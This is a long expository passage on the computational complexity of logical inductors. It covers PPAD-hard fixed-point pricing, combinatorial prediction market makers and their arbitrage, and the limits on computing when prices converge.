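With a single sentence, repeated halving is enough, and 14 halvings match the precision of a grid with 10,240 prices.

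When there are only a few sentences, a good method can skip most of the grid. *Paths Beyond Local Search* gives an upper bound for a discrete version of Brouwer's problem, in which neighbouring grid points never have opposite directions. With N points along each of d dimensions, a search needs at most 7 × N^(d−1) evaluations. For two sentences and N = 10,240, this is about 72,000 evaluations instead of 105 million. But N doubles every day even if L stays the same, so the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of days.

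*Contractions* are maps that bring any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. Suppose a trader buys 0.4 − 0.5p shares, so the adjustment rule turns p into 0.4 + 0.5p. Starting from 0, the price moves to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on. Its distance from the fixed point, 0.8, halves each time and is below 0.001 after ten steps. If each step shrinks distances by a factor of 1 − γ, applying the rule repeatedly takes on the order of (1/γ) × log(1/ε) steps to get within ε of the fixed point, according to *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), so it is slow when γ is tiny.

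Better algorithms exist, but they depend on how one measures distance. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the running time can be polynomial in the number of dimensions, log(1/ε) and log(1/γ). *Polynomial-time computation of ℓp-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) extends this to distances that use fourth powers, sixth powers and so on in place of squares. For other distances, some methods need few evaluations but have to solve a time-consuming fixed-point problem after each one. In *Quadratic Speedup for Computing Contraction Fixed Points*, Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, or by the sum of the differences. For a constant number of dimensions, they halve the exponent of log(1/ε) in the running time, so in four dimensions the time is proportional to the square of log(1/ε) instead of its fourth power.

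MarketMaker's map is not always a contraction. If a trader buys p − 0.5 shares at price p, for example, each application of the adjustment rule doubles the price's distance from 0.5 until the price reaches 0 or 1.

In a *monotone* map, raising some of the input prices never lowers any output price. A trader that tries to keep B's price q at least as high as A's price p produces such a map, which replaces q with max(p, q). On a grid, if every price starts at zero, applying a monotone map repeatedly never lowers a price and eventually reaches a fixed point. With m sentences and N steps for each price, this takes at most m × N rounds. That is reasonable for a coarse grid, but N grows exponentially with the number of digits in each price.

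Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an algorithm that solves the monotone problem with about 5^d × (log N)^(log d) evaluations, and showed that the exponent of log N must grow with log d. In *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, even algorithms that can read the program for the map can't solve the problem in polynomial time. A market that includes negations isn't monotone anyway, because the price of "not A" should fall when the price of A rises.

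### The hardness assumptions after October 2026

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, because PPAD problems would be easy if P equaled NP. The case for hardness therefore rests on the failure to find fast algorithms and on links to other assumptions. Several well-known assumptions about running times turned out to be false in October 2026.

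One of them ruled out running times with an exponent below 2 for finding three numbers that add up to zero, and another ruled out exponents below 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic then refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which is that satisfiability for formulas with n variables and three terms per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new exponent as n × log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor. The saving is small, since log log n/√(log n) is still about 0.97 for a million variables, with logarithms to base 2. Brunner and colleagues also show that many lower bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990.

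The corresponding hypothesis for PPAD has not been refuted. It states that finding the end of a line takes exponential time in the size of the two programs, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that savings like those for satisfiability would fit within these factors. Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, if the hypothesis holds, finding a Nash equilibrium to within some constant accuracy in a two-player game with n actions each takes roughly n^(log n) steps.

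The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture states that generalized circuits remain PPAD-hard for some constant error ε even if a solution may violate a small constant fraction δ of the gates by any amount. OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026, but Anagnostides and colleagues are waiting for human experts to verify it before they treat it as a theorem. If the conjecture holds, a pricing method could not become fast by allowing large errors on a small fraction of the sentences. Whenever more than a fraction δ of the m sentences had errors above ε, the trader could gain more than δ × ε² × m dollars. Finding prices that keep its gain below that amount would therefore be PPAD-hard, even though the amount grows with the number of sentences. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every constant δ above 1/5, so δ can't be too large.

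Cryptography provides further evidence. Batziou and colleagues list several ways to build hard PPAD problems from standard cryptographic assumptions. One relies on the assumption that solving systems of linear equations with small random errors takes nearly exponential time, which is also used in encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A polynomial-time method that could replace MarketMaker for every trader would disprove that assumption.

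## Pricing logically related bets

The fixed-point problem would be hard even if all the sentences were logically unrelated. Logical relations add a separate difficulty, because related sentences should have related prices. Computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the early 2000s in combinatorial prediction markets, where people can bet on compound events such as "the Democrats win Ohio and Florida but not Texas".

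Most betting venues ignore such relations. At a racetrack, a bet on a horse to win does not change the odds that it finishes in the top two (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*). The exchange Intrade offered one bet on Mitt Romney winning the Iowa primary and another on him winning the first five primaries, including Iowa. Nothing stopped the price of the second bet from rising above the price of the first (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012, *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*).

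Suppose a share of A costs 60 cents and a share of "A or B" costs 50 cents. A trader sells a share of A, buys a share of "A or B" and has 10 cents left over.

| World | Owes on A | Receives on "A or B" | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Only B is true | $0 | $1 | $1.10 |
| Both are false | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The trader gains at least 10 cents in every world. Such a riskless profit is called arbitrage, and prices that rule it out are called coherent.

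Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock describe coherence geometrically, using the framework in Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan's *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010). A list of prices is coherent if it is a weighted average of the payoffs in the possible worlds. In the example, the payoffs of A and "A or B" are (1, 1), (0, 1) or (0, 0). The weighted averages of these three points fill a triangle in which A never costs more than "A or B". The prices (0.60, 0.50) lie outside it. With n events, the shape can have 2^n corners.

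### The logarithmic market scoring rule

With so many possible bets, a trader will rarely find someone who wants the other side of a particular one. Combinatorial markets therefore often use an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for every bet and takes the other side itself. The best known is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. It treats each complete outcome ω as a security that pays 1 dollar if that outcome occurs, and records the number of shares sold, q_ω. Its cost function is

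C(q) = b × ln(sum over all outcomes ω of e^(q_ω/b))

A trader whose purchase changes the numbers from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The constant b determines how many shares it takes to move the prices. The current price of outcome ω is

e^(q_ω/b) / (sum over all outcomes τ of e^(q_τ/b))

and a compound bet costs as much as all the outcomes in which it pays.

Two events, A and B, have four possible outcomes, which start at 0.25 each, so A costs 0.50 and "A or B" costs 0.75. Let b be 10, and suppose someone buys 4.05 shares of A. This multiplies the weights of the two outcomes where A is true by e^0.405, or 1.5, so the four weights are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. A now costs 3/5 = 0.60, and "A or B" costs 4/5 = 0.80, although nobody has traded it. The trader pays 10 × ln(5/4), or 2.23 dollars. A can never cost more than "A or B", because the price of "A or B" includes the price of every outcome where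 A is true.

If the market starts with no shares sold, the market maker can lose at most b × ln N dollars, where N is the number of outcomes. For n yes-or-no events, N is 2^n and the limit is b × n × ln 2, the same as for n separate markets. Compound bets therefore don't require a larger subsidy, but they require far more computation. Fifty states have 2^50 combinations of results, about 10^15, and both formulas sum over all of them.

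Each new event doubles the number of outcomes, and a logical relation may remove only a few of them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) gives the example of three propositions that cannot all be true, which still leaves seven of the eight combinations of truth values.

### How hard matching and pricing are

The sum over 2^n outcomes can sometimes be computed without adding every term. If people bet only on single events, for example, it equals a product of n sums with two terms each. A general shortcut for compound bets is unlikely to exist.

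In *Betting Boolean-Style*, Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues (2003) studied an auctioneer who matches orders without taking risk. Suppose one person offers to sell a bet on "A and B" at 0.20, another offers to sell one on "A and not B" at 0.10, and a third bids 0.40 for a bet on A. The first two bets together pay the same as a bet on A, so the auctioneer can accept all three orders and keep 0.10.

Finding such matches is hard in general, even if the auctioneer can fill orders in part. Suppose the only order is a bid of 0.50 for some formula. The auctioneer can accept it without risk only if no combination of events makes the formula true, and deciding this is as hard as satisfiability. If the auctioneer must fill each order completely or not at all, the problem is probably harder, because even checking that a proposed set of orders is safe is the same kind of problem. Fortnow and colleagues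 stress that these are worst cases and that most sets of orders might be easy to match.

Chen and colleagues showed that pricing by the logarithmic rule is #P-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their result holds even if traders can make only very simple kinds of bets:

| Allowed bets | Matching orders | Logarithmic pricing |
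|---|---|---|
| Any logical formula | co-NP-complete with partial filling, Σ₂ᵖ-complete without | #P-hard |
| "And" or "or" of two events or their negations | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| "Horse i finishes in position j" | polynomial time with partial filling | #P-hard |
| "Horse i beats horse j" | NP-hard | #P-hard |

The proof for bets on two events shows how to use a program that prices bets to count the solutions of a logical formula. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not A or B)", which is true in the two outcomes where B is true. Suppose every outcome starts with a weight of 1, and traders buy enough bets on each of the formula's two parts to quadruple the weight of every outcome where that part is true. The two outcomes that make both parts true then have a weight of 16 each, and the other two have a weight of 4 each. The weights add up to 40, and dividing by 16 and rounding down gives 2, the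 number of solutions.

With n events, a factor of 2^n ensures that all the non-solutions together weigh less than one solution. The same calculation therefore counts the solutions of any formula of this kind. Chen and colleagues show how to recover the total weight from the market's prices, so a fast pricing program could be used to count solutions quickly. Counting the solutions of such a formula is #P-hard, even though finding one is easy.

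*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that pricing is also #P-hard for a market maker that sets prices so that the average logarithm of its wealth, taken over all outcomes, never changes. The most this market maker can lose does not depend on the number of outcomes, which makes it easier to add new ones.

Coherent prices can be easy to find if they don't have to respond to trades. If all combinations of events are possible, a market maker could pick one and price each bet at 1 if it wins under that combination and 0 if it loses. These prices are coherent but useless, since they ignore the traders. The hardness results concern prices that are coherent and also respond to trades in a prescribed way.

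### Bets that are easy to price

Knockout tournaments are a useful exception. With 64 teams there are 63 games and 2^63 possible outcomes, about 9 × 10^18. Chen and colleagues describe a polynomial-time method, found by Chen, Goel and Pennock, for pricing bets on how far a team will advance. The method represents the prices as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend directly on which others. Once the winner of a game is fixed, the earlier games that led to it have no effect on the rest of the tournament, so the program can do the sum one game at a time. According to *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations* (2008), Chen, Goel and Pennock also showed that pricing becomes NP-hard when traders may use a more general betting language.

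Bets on intervals, such as "the share price will end between 40 and 55 dollars", are also easy to price. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents markets for them in which the time per operation grows only logarithmically. A search tree can store totals for smaller and smaller ranges, so each trade changes only a few totals.

Chen and colleagues propose an approximation for pricing bets on the positions of horses. The market maker keeps a table of the probability that each horse finishes in each position. After each trade, it changes the relevant entries, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to about 1. With ten horses, the table has 100 entries, compared with 3,628,800 possible finishing orders.

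Another option is to estimate prices from a random sample of outcomes, as Yahoo's game Predictalot did. The game attracted thousands of sports fans, but its estimates fluctuated, which annoyed users and made it hard to control the market maker's losses.

### Removing some of the arbitrage

Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock give up on full coherence. Their market maker runs many small, independent markets and looks for incoherent prices between them, a method called constraint generation. It checks several kinds of rules, including these:

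- "A and B" and "A and not B" must together cost as much as A.
- A conjunction cannot cost more than any of its parts.
- "A or B or C" must cost at least as much as A, B and C together, minus the prices of "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C".

When the program finds a violation, the market maker carries out the arbitrage itself. Suppose A costs 0.60 and "A or B" costs 0.50, in two separate logarithmic markets with b = 10. The market maker sells about two shares of A and buys about two of "A or B", which moves both prices to about 0.55. It makes a riskless profit of about 10 cents, which offsets some of its losses to traders. Some arbitrage opportunities may remain because the rules don't cover every logical relation.

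To test the method, they used more than 300,000 probability estimates from 16,000 people before the 2008 US presidential election. They turned each estimate into a trader with a fixed budget who buys until the price reaches the estimate or the money runs out. Ten states have only 1,024 possible outcomes, so they could also compute exact logarithmic prices. Constraint generation produced clearly better forecasts than independent markets except when budgets were close to 1 dollar. It did about as well as exact pricing on one measure of accuracy and better on another. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes a later public market on the 2012 elections that used a version of this market maker and let users choose from millions of predictions.

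In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) remove arbitrage by moving prices to the nearest coherent list, measuring distance in a way that fits the market's cost function. Their program builds this list as a weighted average of possible outcomes. At each step, an integer-programming solver, a general tool for optimizing over yes-or-no choices, finds the next outcome to include. The solver can take exponential time in the worst case but is often fast in practice. They tested the method on bets from the 2010 US college basketball tournament.

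Independent markets can also do well without any such correction. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, split the error of a market's forecast into three parts:

- sampling error, because traders have only noisy information
- bias, because the market maker's pricing rule affects how much they trade
- convergence error, because prices may not have settled yet

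Only bias and convergence error depend on the market's design, and changing b reduces one while increasing the other. When b is small, halving it roughly halves the bias but doubles the number of trades needed for prices to settle. At equal bias, independent markets need between half and twice as many trades as the logarithmic rule to reach the same convergence error. Linking the prices therefore saves at most half the trades, and may require up to twice as many.

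This model covers several outcomes of which exactly one occurs, so the only logical rule is that the prices add up to 1. Its traders also trade repeatedly, so they can correct bad prices themselves. In the 2008 election data, each simulated trader placed one order, often on a compound event. News about Ohio could affect the price of "Ohio and Florida" only if the market maker linked the prices or someone happened to trade that bet, which probably explains why linked prices helped more there.

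### Arbitrage on real markets

Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market, shows how well traders correct incoherent prices when the platform doesn't. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examines 173 basketball games. If the favourite wins by at least two points, it also wins the game, but the bets on these two outcomes trade separately. When the bet on the larger margin costs more than the bet on a win, a trader can buy "the favourite wins" and "the favourite does not win by two or more" for less than a dollar in total, and at least one of them must pay a dollar.

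Cheng and colleagues found 290 such opportunities, nearly all during play and mostly near the end of games. The median opportunity lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1 percent. In 77 percent of cases, the number of shares on offer limited the trade to an average of 14.8 shares, for a profit of about 15 cents at a 1 percent return.

Most of the measured profits come from simpler relations. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimate that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. About $29 million came from sets of outcomes of which exactly one occurs, and nearly all the rest came from "yes" and "no" shares in the same event. Only about $95,000 came from logical relations between different markets.

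Such relations are hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to examine 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election, and it classified 1,576 of them as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check left 13 pairs that met the definition of arbitrage across markets. One pair consisted of a market on who would win the popular vote and a market on whether the winner of the popular vote would become president.

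*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) reports much lower profits for the same year, $291,424, because it counts only trades linked to a specific way of securing the profit. It also excludes arbitrage between "yes" and "no" shares in the same event, since Polymarket keeps a single list of orders for both. In a week of data with more than 308 million messages, the two sides failed to mirror each other only 20 times, apparently because of technical glitches.

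Gebele and colleagues also found that traders correct prices much better when they can take their profit immediately. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will occur. A share of "not A" and a share of "not B" together pay the same as 1 dollar plus a share of C. Polymarket lets traders convert the two "not" shares into the dollar and the share of C at any time, but doesn't allow the reverse. In a sample from April and May 2026, the researchers found 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could exploit through this conversion, and 2,098 in the opposite direction. In their full data, traders earned about 1.09 million dollars by converting shares and only 32,000 dollars by buying complete sets, which normally tie up the money until the event is decided.

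### What LIA leaves to its traders

LIA has no rule that prices must be coherent. MarketMaker treats A and "A or B" as unrelated sentences, and only the traders' orders link their prices. Let p be the price of A and q the price of "A or B". One trader on TradingFirm's list sells max(0, p − q) shares of A each day and buys the same number of "A or B". At prices of 0.60 and 0.50, it trades 0.1 shares of each and gains at least 1 cent. Whenever p exceeds q, its gain that day is at least (p − q)², so if p − q stayed above some positive amount forever, this trader would exploit the market.

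On any given day, LIA doesn't search for every logical relation between the sentences or compute a probability for every possible world. It therefore avoids the #P-hard sums of the logarithmic rule, but its prices may be incoherent for a long time. A relation starts to affect prices only once a trader that uses it has joined, and some relations must also be proved first.

Budgeter still has to check the plausible worlds each day, which is the same kind of problem as the auctioneer's. If a trader sells shares of a formula, for example, Budgeter has to check whether the formula is true in any plausible world, because the sale can lose money only in such a world.

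This check has to value all of the trader's bets together in each plausible world. In the example with A and "A or B", the trader could lose 4 cents a day on its sales of A if A is true, and 5 cents a day on its purchases of "A or B" if "A or B" is false. No plausible world makes A true and "A or B" false, so the trader can't take both losses, and it gains at least 1 cent a day in every plausible world. If Budgeter valued each bet separately and added up the possible losses, a budget of 9 dollars would run out after 100 days, and any larger budget would run out eventually. The trader would then have to stop, and the incoherent prices could persist.

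An approximate check could also make Budgeter overlook a plausible world. A trader could then lose more than its budget in that world, and the proof that limits the other traders' total losses to 2 dollars would no longer work. By contrast, a market maker that overlooks a logical relation only leaves some arbitrage for others to find.

Budgeter's problem is still easier than logarithmic pricing in one respect, because for any given list of prices it requires only the world that needs the largest cut, not a sum over all worlds. A solver like the one in Kroer and colleagues' method might often find that world without listing the others. But LIA's formula has a term for every plausible world, and even a faster check would not make MarketMaker's fixed-point search any easier.

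## How long the prices take to settle

Anyone who wants LIA's price for a particular conjecture has to decide how many days to run it. Every logical inductor's prices converge, but no program can compute all the limits, and no computable rule can determine for every sentence when its price is close to its limit.

Knowing the limit of every sequence in a family doesn't always make it possible to compute when each one settles. For example, any computer program defines a sequence whose value on day n is 1 if the program stops at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. A program stops at most once, so every such sequence converges to 0. But no algorithm can compute, for every program, a day after which its sequence stays at 0. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because a program that hasn't stopped by that day never will.

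### Why every price converges

Garrabrant and colleagues prove convergence with a continuous version of the cautious trader that buys low and sells high. Suppose the price of a sentence falls below 0.40 infinitely often and rises above 0.60 infinitely often. The trader starts buying when the price drops below 0.45 and holds a full share by the time it is below 0.40. It starts selling when the price rises above 0.55 and has sold everything by the time it is above 0.60.

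Each full swing earns the trader at least 10 cents, and the trader never loses more than 50 cents, so infinitely many swings would let it exploit the prices. A price that never settled would cross some pair of thresholds infinitely often, and the same strategy works for any pair.

The price of each sentence converges, but the prices do not converge uniformly across all sentences. On any given day, LIA gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems have a price of 0, which is $1 too low.

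### Computing in the limit

The limiting prices are limit-computable because LIA produces a computable sequence of guesses that converges to them. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam both published studies of such procedures in 1965. The standard example is a program that guesses whether another program ever stops. It answers "no" at first and switches to "yes" if the other program stops. Its final answer is always right, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final. This program changes its answer at most once, whereas a price may go up and down many times.

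Joseph Shoenfield's 1959 limit lemma identifies exactly which functions this method can compute. A function is limit-computable if and only if a program could compute it with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a program stops.

An algorithm with such an oracle could find a limiting price by asking, on each day, whether the price will ever differ from that day's by more than 0.01. The oracle can answer because a program that searches the later days for such a difference stops exactly when there is one. Since the price converges, the answer is eventually no, and that day's price is within 0.01 of the limit. A sequence of guesses can in turn approximate the oracle. On day n, the guess is that any program still running after n steps will run forever. For each program, the guess is correct from some day on.

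### Why no program can compute the limits

No program can compute all the limiting prices of a logical inductor over arithmetic, even to within 1/3. If one could, its approximations would be at least 2/3 for theorems, whose limiting price is 1, and at most 1/3 for refutable sentences, whose limiting price is 0. By answering "yes" above 1/2 and "no" otherwise, the program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do, even if it may answer either way on undecidable sentences.

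No program can do this. Given such a separator, we could write a program Q that runs the separator on the sentence "Q outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) Arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes, so it refutes the sentence in the first case and proves it in the second, and the separator is wrong in both.

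It follows that a logical inductor's prices can't all approach their limits from below. If they did, the price of A would always be a lower bound on its limit. Since the limits of A and "not A" add up to 1, 1 minus the price of "not A" would be an upper bound. A program could wait until the two bounds were within 1/3 of each other and report either one. It would then have computed the limit to within 1/3, which we have just seen is impossible. Some prices must therefore be above their limits at some point and fall later, so a high price today may not last.

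### No computable deadline for theorems

The price of a theorem converges to 1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no general way to compute when it will get close. No computable function can take any sentence A and margin e and return a day after which, if A is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − e. This holds for every logical inductor, provided that the theory can describe computations.

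The proof shows that a computable f would let a program decide whether any given sentence A is a theorem. The program runs two searches side by side:

- It looks for a proof of A. If it finds one, it answers "theorem".
- It looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(A, 1/b) on which the price of A is at most 1 − 1/b. If it finds them, it answers "not a theorem".

If A is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the other search can't succeed because f rules out such a low price. If A is not a theorem, the search for a proof goes on forever, so the program stops only if the other search succeeds. Suppose the price of A tends to 0.97. The search finds nothing for b = 10, because the price stays above 0.90. For b = 50 the threshold is 0.98, and the price is eventually below it on a day after f(A, 1/50). The program therefore always correctly decides whether A is a theorem. No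 program can do that for a theory that describes computations, so f can't be computable.

The claim that an unprovable sentence has a limiting price below 1 needs justification. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. Without it, the price of an unprovable sentence might tend to 1, and both searches could run forever. For example, a market could price every sentence at 1 until a refutation appeared. Theorems would then have a price of 1 from the start, and f could return day 1 for every input. This market isn't a logical inductor, however, because it prices both an undecidable sentence and its negation at 1 forever.

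Garrabrant and colleagues prove non-dogmatism by describing a trader that would exploit any market that violated it. Suppose the price of a sentence tends to 0 although the sentence is never refuted. The trader buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, so it spends less than a dollar in total however many shares it buys. Because the sentence is never refuted, it is always true in some plausible world, where each share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible winnings would therefore grow without limit, and it would exploit the market. Similarly, a trader that sells shares of an unprovable sentence at prices ever closer to 1 shows that the sentence's price can't tend to 1.

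The proposition rules out a single program that gives the right date for every sentence. For any one sentence and margin, the date is still computable, because it is a fixed number and some program prints it.

The same limitation applies to the results about patterns. When an efficient program prints one theorem per day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, but Garrabrant and colleagues set no limit on how many days pass before these prices stay close to 1. No computable rule could set such a limit for all efficient sequences of theorems, because some of them repeat a single theorem every day, and for those the rule would supply the dates that the proposition rules out.

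### What LIA guarantees instead

LIA's construction does provide one explicit bound. MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below 1 dollar, and the proof that TradingFirm wins whenever one of its members does shows that the other budgeted traders can lose at most 2 dollars between them. Let G be the gain of trader k with a budget of b dollars, in any plausible world on any day. Its weight is 2^-(k+b), so

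2^-(k+b) × G − 2 < 1

and therefore

G < 3 × 2^(k+b)

For trader 100 with a budget of 1 dollar, this is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. If the trader's losses stay below its budget, copies with larger budgets make the same trades, and including them halves the figure.

Limiting a trader's profit also limits how often the market can make a mistake that the trader can exploit. Suppose trader 100 buys below 0.45 and sells above 0.55. It earns at least 10 cents on every full swing in the price, so the price can make at most about 7.6 × 10^31 full swings after day 100. Each swing takes at least two days, and the universe is only about 5 × 10^12 days old, so the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

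Much of this number comes from the weights. TradingFirm halves the weight at each place on the list, but the proof only requires the weights to have a finite sum. If trader k had a total weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 2^-k, the weights would still add up to 1 and the other traders would still lose at most 2 dollars. Trader 100 could then gain at most 3 × 100 × 101 × 2 = 60,600 dollars, which allows about 606,000 swings. Under any choice of weights that add up to 1, some traders must have small weights, since at least one of any thousand traders has a weight of 1/1,000 or less.

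Someone who knew that the price would make exactly 17 swings could not tell in advance when they would happen, but could run LIA, count to 17 and know that there would be no more. LIA gives only an upper limit on the number of swings, so after 17 swings, the eighteenth may come tomorrow, in a billion years or never. With the original weights, an oracle for the halting problem could find the exact number with about 106 yes-or-no questions of the form "will there be at least j swings?", halving the range each time.

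### Profits have to wait for proofs

When a trader bets on theorems, how long the prices take to settle depends on when the theorems are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in which the first theorem takes 1 day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100 days, and so on. Suppose trader 2 has a budget of 1 dollar and buys a share of the day's sentence whenever the price is below 0.90 and it has no other bet open. Every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, so each share pays 1 dollar once its sentence is proved, a profit of more than 10 cents. By the bound, the trader can gain at most 24 dollars from LIA, so it completes fewer than 240 purchases.

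| Purchase | Earliest day it can buy | Day the proof arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 10^10 |
| 3 | 10^10 + 1 | 10^(10^10) |

The second proof arrives after about 27 million years. Until then, the market can underprice every new sentence in the sequence, and this trader can't respond because its money is tied up. The trader can't make its fourth purchase until after day 10^(10^10), and the bound allows more than 200 purchases after that.

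Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer trader could profit faster. For example, the trader above could buy a hundredth of a share of each of a hundred sentences. It would then bet on many more days, but each bet might earn only a tenth of a cent. A larger budget would also let it keep more bets open, but each extra dollar doubles the bound on its profit.

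A small change can at least make the market react as soon as a proof arrives. Suppose a program can list each day's proved sentences in polynomial time, and the market sets the price of every listed sentence to exactly 1. The new prices still form a logical inductor. A share of a listed sentence costs 1 dollar and is worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, so trading it brings no gain or loss, and all other prices stay the same. An efficient trader can also work out which prices the change affects, so any trader that exploited the new prices could be rewritten to exploit the old ones.

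In this market, a theorem's price reaches 1 no later than the day of its proof and stays there. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because no computable function gives, for every sentence, the time its proof would take to arrive if it had one.

### Overwriting the early prices

LIA's profit bound does not hold for every logical inductor. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. Their example sets every price to 0 on day 23, but a logical inductor would still be one if every price were 0 on the first 10^100 days.

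The proof shows that a trader which exploits one of the markets can be adapted to exploit the other. The trader may not work unchanged. Suppose that each day it buys a number of shares of a sentence equal to that sentence's price on day 1. If that price was 0.5 in the first market and someone has overwritten it with 0 in the second, the trader buys half a share every day in the first market and nothing in the second.

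The adapted trader therefore carries a fixed table of the first market's early prices and uses them in place of the actual prices wherever its formulas refer to the overwritten days. The table is finite, so the trader remains efficient. From the first unchanged day on, it makes the same trades at the same prices as the original trader. Their total profits can differ only because of trades made on the overwritten days, and by at most a fixed amount. If one trader has unlimited gains and limited losses, so does the other.

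The logical induction criterion alone therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the price of any sentence by a given day. For any day, some logical inductor still prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0 on that day. The overwriting could also improve the prices, for instance by inserting the right answers to a million solved problems. A claim about prices on a particular day has to be based on a particular algorithm, such as LIA with a specified list of traders.

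Replacing the prices on infinitely many days can stop a market from being a logical inductor, even if the new prices are better. For example, if an oracle posted the limiting prices every day from the start, a trader could exploit them, according to *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*.

The argument uses an infinite series of yes-or-no sentences that the theory leaves open. A description of the series lists the answers to the first several sentences. Adding a yes or a no for the next sentence gives two longer descriptions, and at least one of them has at most half the price of the original. Some infinite series of answers therefore has descriptions whose prices fall by half or more at every step. A trader can buy more shares of each description as the prices fall, keeping its total spending bounded while the value of its shares grows without limit in the world where those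 answers are correct. A market that jumps straight to its limiting prices therefore fails the criterion, so the criterion constrains how prices move towards their limits.

### Computing time against waiting time

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to converge. They suggest measuring this trade-off as an open problem. They designed their definitions for clear theorems rather than efficient algorithms, and their only result on convergence rates is the proposition about theorems. Because the proposition applies to every logical inductor, extra computing time can't produce a computable deadline for all theorems.

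Extra time can still make prices accurate earlier. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example with two markets. Each day has a sentence that is true exactly when the first market's price for it that day is below 0.50. The first market's prices for these sentences tend to 0.50, as any logical inductor's prices do for such sentences about itself. The second market is built like LIA, but its traders may run for a number of steps polynomial in f(n), where f(n) is the number of steps it takes to compute the first market's price on day n.

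One of these slower traders can compute the first market's price and determine whether the day's sentence is true. The second market's price for that sentence therefore approaches the truth, while the first market's stays near 0.50. To achieve this accuracy, the second market needs a running time that exceeds every polynomial in f(n), by the argument that no logical inductor runs in polynomial time.

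Counting days alone can mislead, because a market can appear to converge faster just by skipping days. If a market publishes only LIA's prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, it reaches any given price list in far fewer days, but computing that list takes the same work. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that such a market can even withstand exponential-time traders. A fair comparison would count the total computing steps needed before a price is accurate.

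Admitting traders slowly has the opposite effect, reducing the work each day but increasing the number of days. The earlier example replaced a list on which trader k has the clock n^k with one that raises the exponent only when k doubles. This moved the first trader with the clock n^10 from place 10 to place 512. For a budget of 1 dollar, the move raises the limit on that trader's profit from 6,144 dollars to about 8 × 10^154 dollars.

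Nearly all of this increase is avoidable, because a trader's weight doesn't have to depend on its starting day. LIA could keep the original list and weights but let trader k start on day 2^(k−1). Only four traders would be active on day 10, and together they could write 11,110 symbols. Trader 10 would still join on day 512, but its profit from then on would be limited to 6,144 dollars. However, the delay would keep trader 10 from influencing prices for 502 days, from day 10 to day 511.

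## Changing the traders or the way they trade

LIA needs a list of traders, a format for their orders and a list of proved sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method doesn't depend on polynomial time or on one particular format. Other choices can reduce the computation needed for a day's prices, but they usually weaken what the prices guarantee. Some researchers have replaced the logical induction criterion with a different standard.

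### Linear-time traders

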